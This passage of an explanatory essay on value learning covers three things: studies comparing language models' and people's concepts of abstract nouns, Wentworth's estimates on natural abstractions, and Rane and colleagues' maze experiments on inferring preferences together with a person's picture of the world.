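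Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models what comes to mind for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four types, such as word associations and emotions, and compared how often models and people gave each type for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. Their answers were also more similar to one another's than to people's, so learners can form similar concepts that differ from ours.

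When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion and morality, the best correlation rose to 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. The models therefore have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do unless prompted. Most of this evidence concerns abstract words in general, and neither study tested what the models count as a "person".

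In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth put the chance that the things people care about are natural categories at 85% or more. He was much less sure that human values themselves are, mainly because values differ so much between cultures. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce an aligned AI without special effort.

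Another participant in these discussions compared human values to the shape of a human body. Aliens who had never met us would probably have a concept of a sphere but not of our shape, which they would need once they met us. Similarly, an AI that deals with people all day may learn what they mean by "person", including their disagreement about embryos.

### Working out what someone wants from what they notice

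*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) connects concepts to values more directly. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what someone wants from what they do. The usual method assumes that the person understands the situation correctly. If a driver starts to merge into a car in their blind spot, an AI using this method may conclude that the driver wants a collision.

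Their main example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant, and an observer may wrongly infer that she likes it better. To avoid this mistake, the AI can infer Alice's preferences R and her picture of the world T̃ together from her route ζ:

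P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice always goes to her favourite among the places she thinks she can reach. Before watching her, the AI gives a 50% chance to her preferring the bakery and, independently, a 50% chance to her knowing about the unlocked building. She would go to the bakery only if both were true. Seeing her at the fast food restaurant leaves three equally likely possibilities, so the chance that she prefers the bakery falls to 1/3, not 0. If she later walks to a bakery on an open street, the AI can conclude that she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the building.

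Rane and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some had lighter squares, called notches, that a traveller could walk through. Simulated travellers either used the notches or treated whole blocks as solid. In the hardest scenario, the traveller preferred pink but ignored the notches, so it reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The usual method inferred with high confidence that the traveller preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, and in the easier scenarios, where the traveller used the notches, it did about as well as the usual method.

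The team then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked which goal each traveller preferred.

| Traveller | People who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |

People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the usual method's. These correlations appear to rest on only four scenarios, so the difference between them means little. The 70% figure is better evidence, since the usual method got that scenario wrong. The conference version by Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) adds a test in which people's answers about travellers who ignored notches differed significantly with the traveller's true preference, as the joint method predicts.

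However, the instructions told participants that some travellers might not pay attention to the notches, and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. The experiment shows that people can use this information, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. The researchers also gave the joint method the two possible ways of seeing the maze. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have far too many features for anyone to list the possibilities by hand.

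They also borrow a mathematical limit on how much an AI could lose by ignoring the difference between the real world and the demonstrator's picture of it:

loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · (largest mismatch between the two)

R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ, which is less than 1, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current step's. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Misreading what someone believes about the world can therefore greatly reduce the reward in long tasks, though an upper limit doesn't show that it usually does.

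The same reasoning applies to "person". A man who steps on a blanket without knowing that someone is under it may care a great deal about people, and an observer who assumes he knew would misjudge him. Disputes about embryos are harder to interpret. A woman who supports research on embryos may believe that they aren't persons, or she may believe that they are but give more weight to future patients. Another maze could reveal whether Alice knew about the unlocked building, but an observer might have to ask this woman what she believes.

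In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. That may be too strong, since people with different concepts of a person still learn a lot about one another's values, often by arguing. The mazes provide good evidence for the more modest claim that an AI will misread people's values if it misunderstands how they see the world.

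Rane and colleagues argue that perception is a component of learning values, not a model of it. A household robot that doesn't recognise a person under a blanket can't protect that person, however good its values are, and it will misunderstand why everyone else walks around the blanket. Adding blankets to its training pictures would help with both problems. This is a reason to study vision even if a method for repairing bird classifiers can't also repair an AI's concept of harm.
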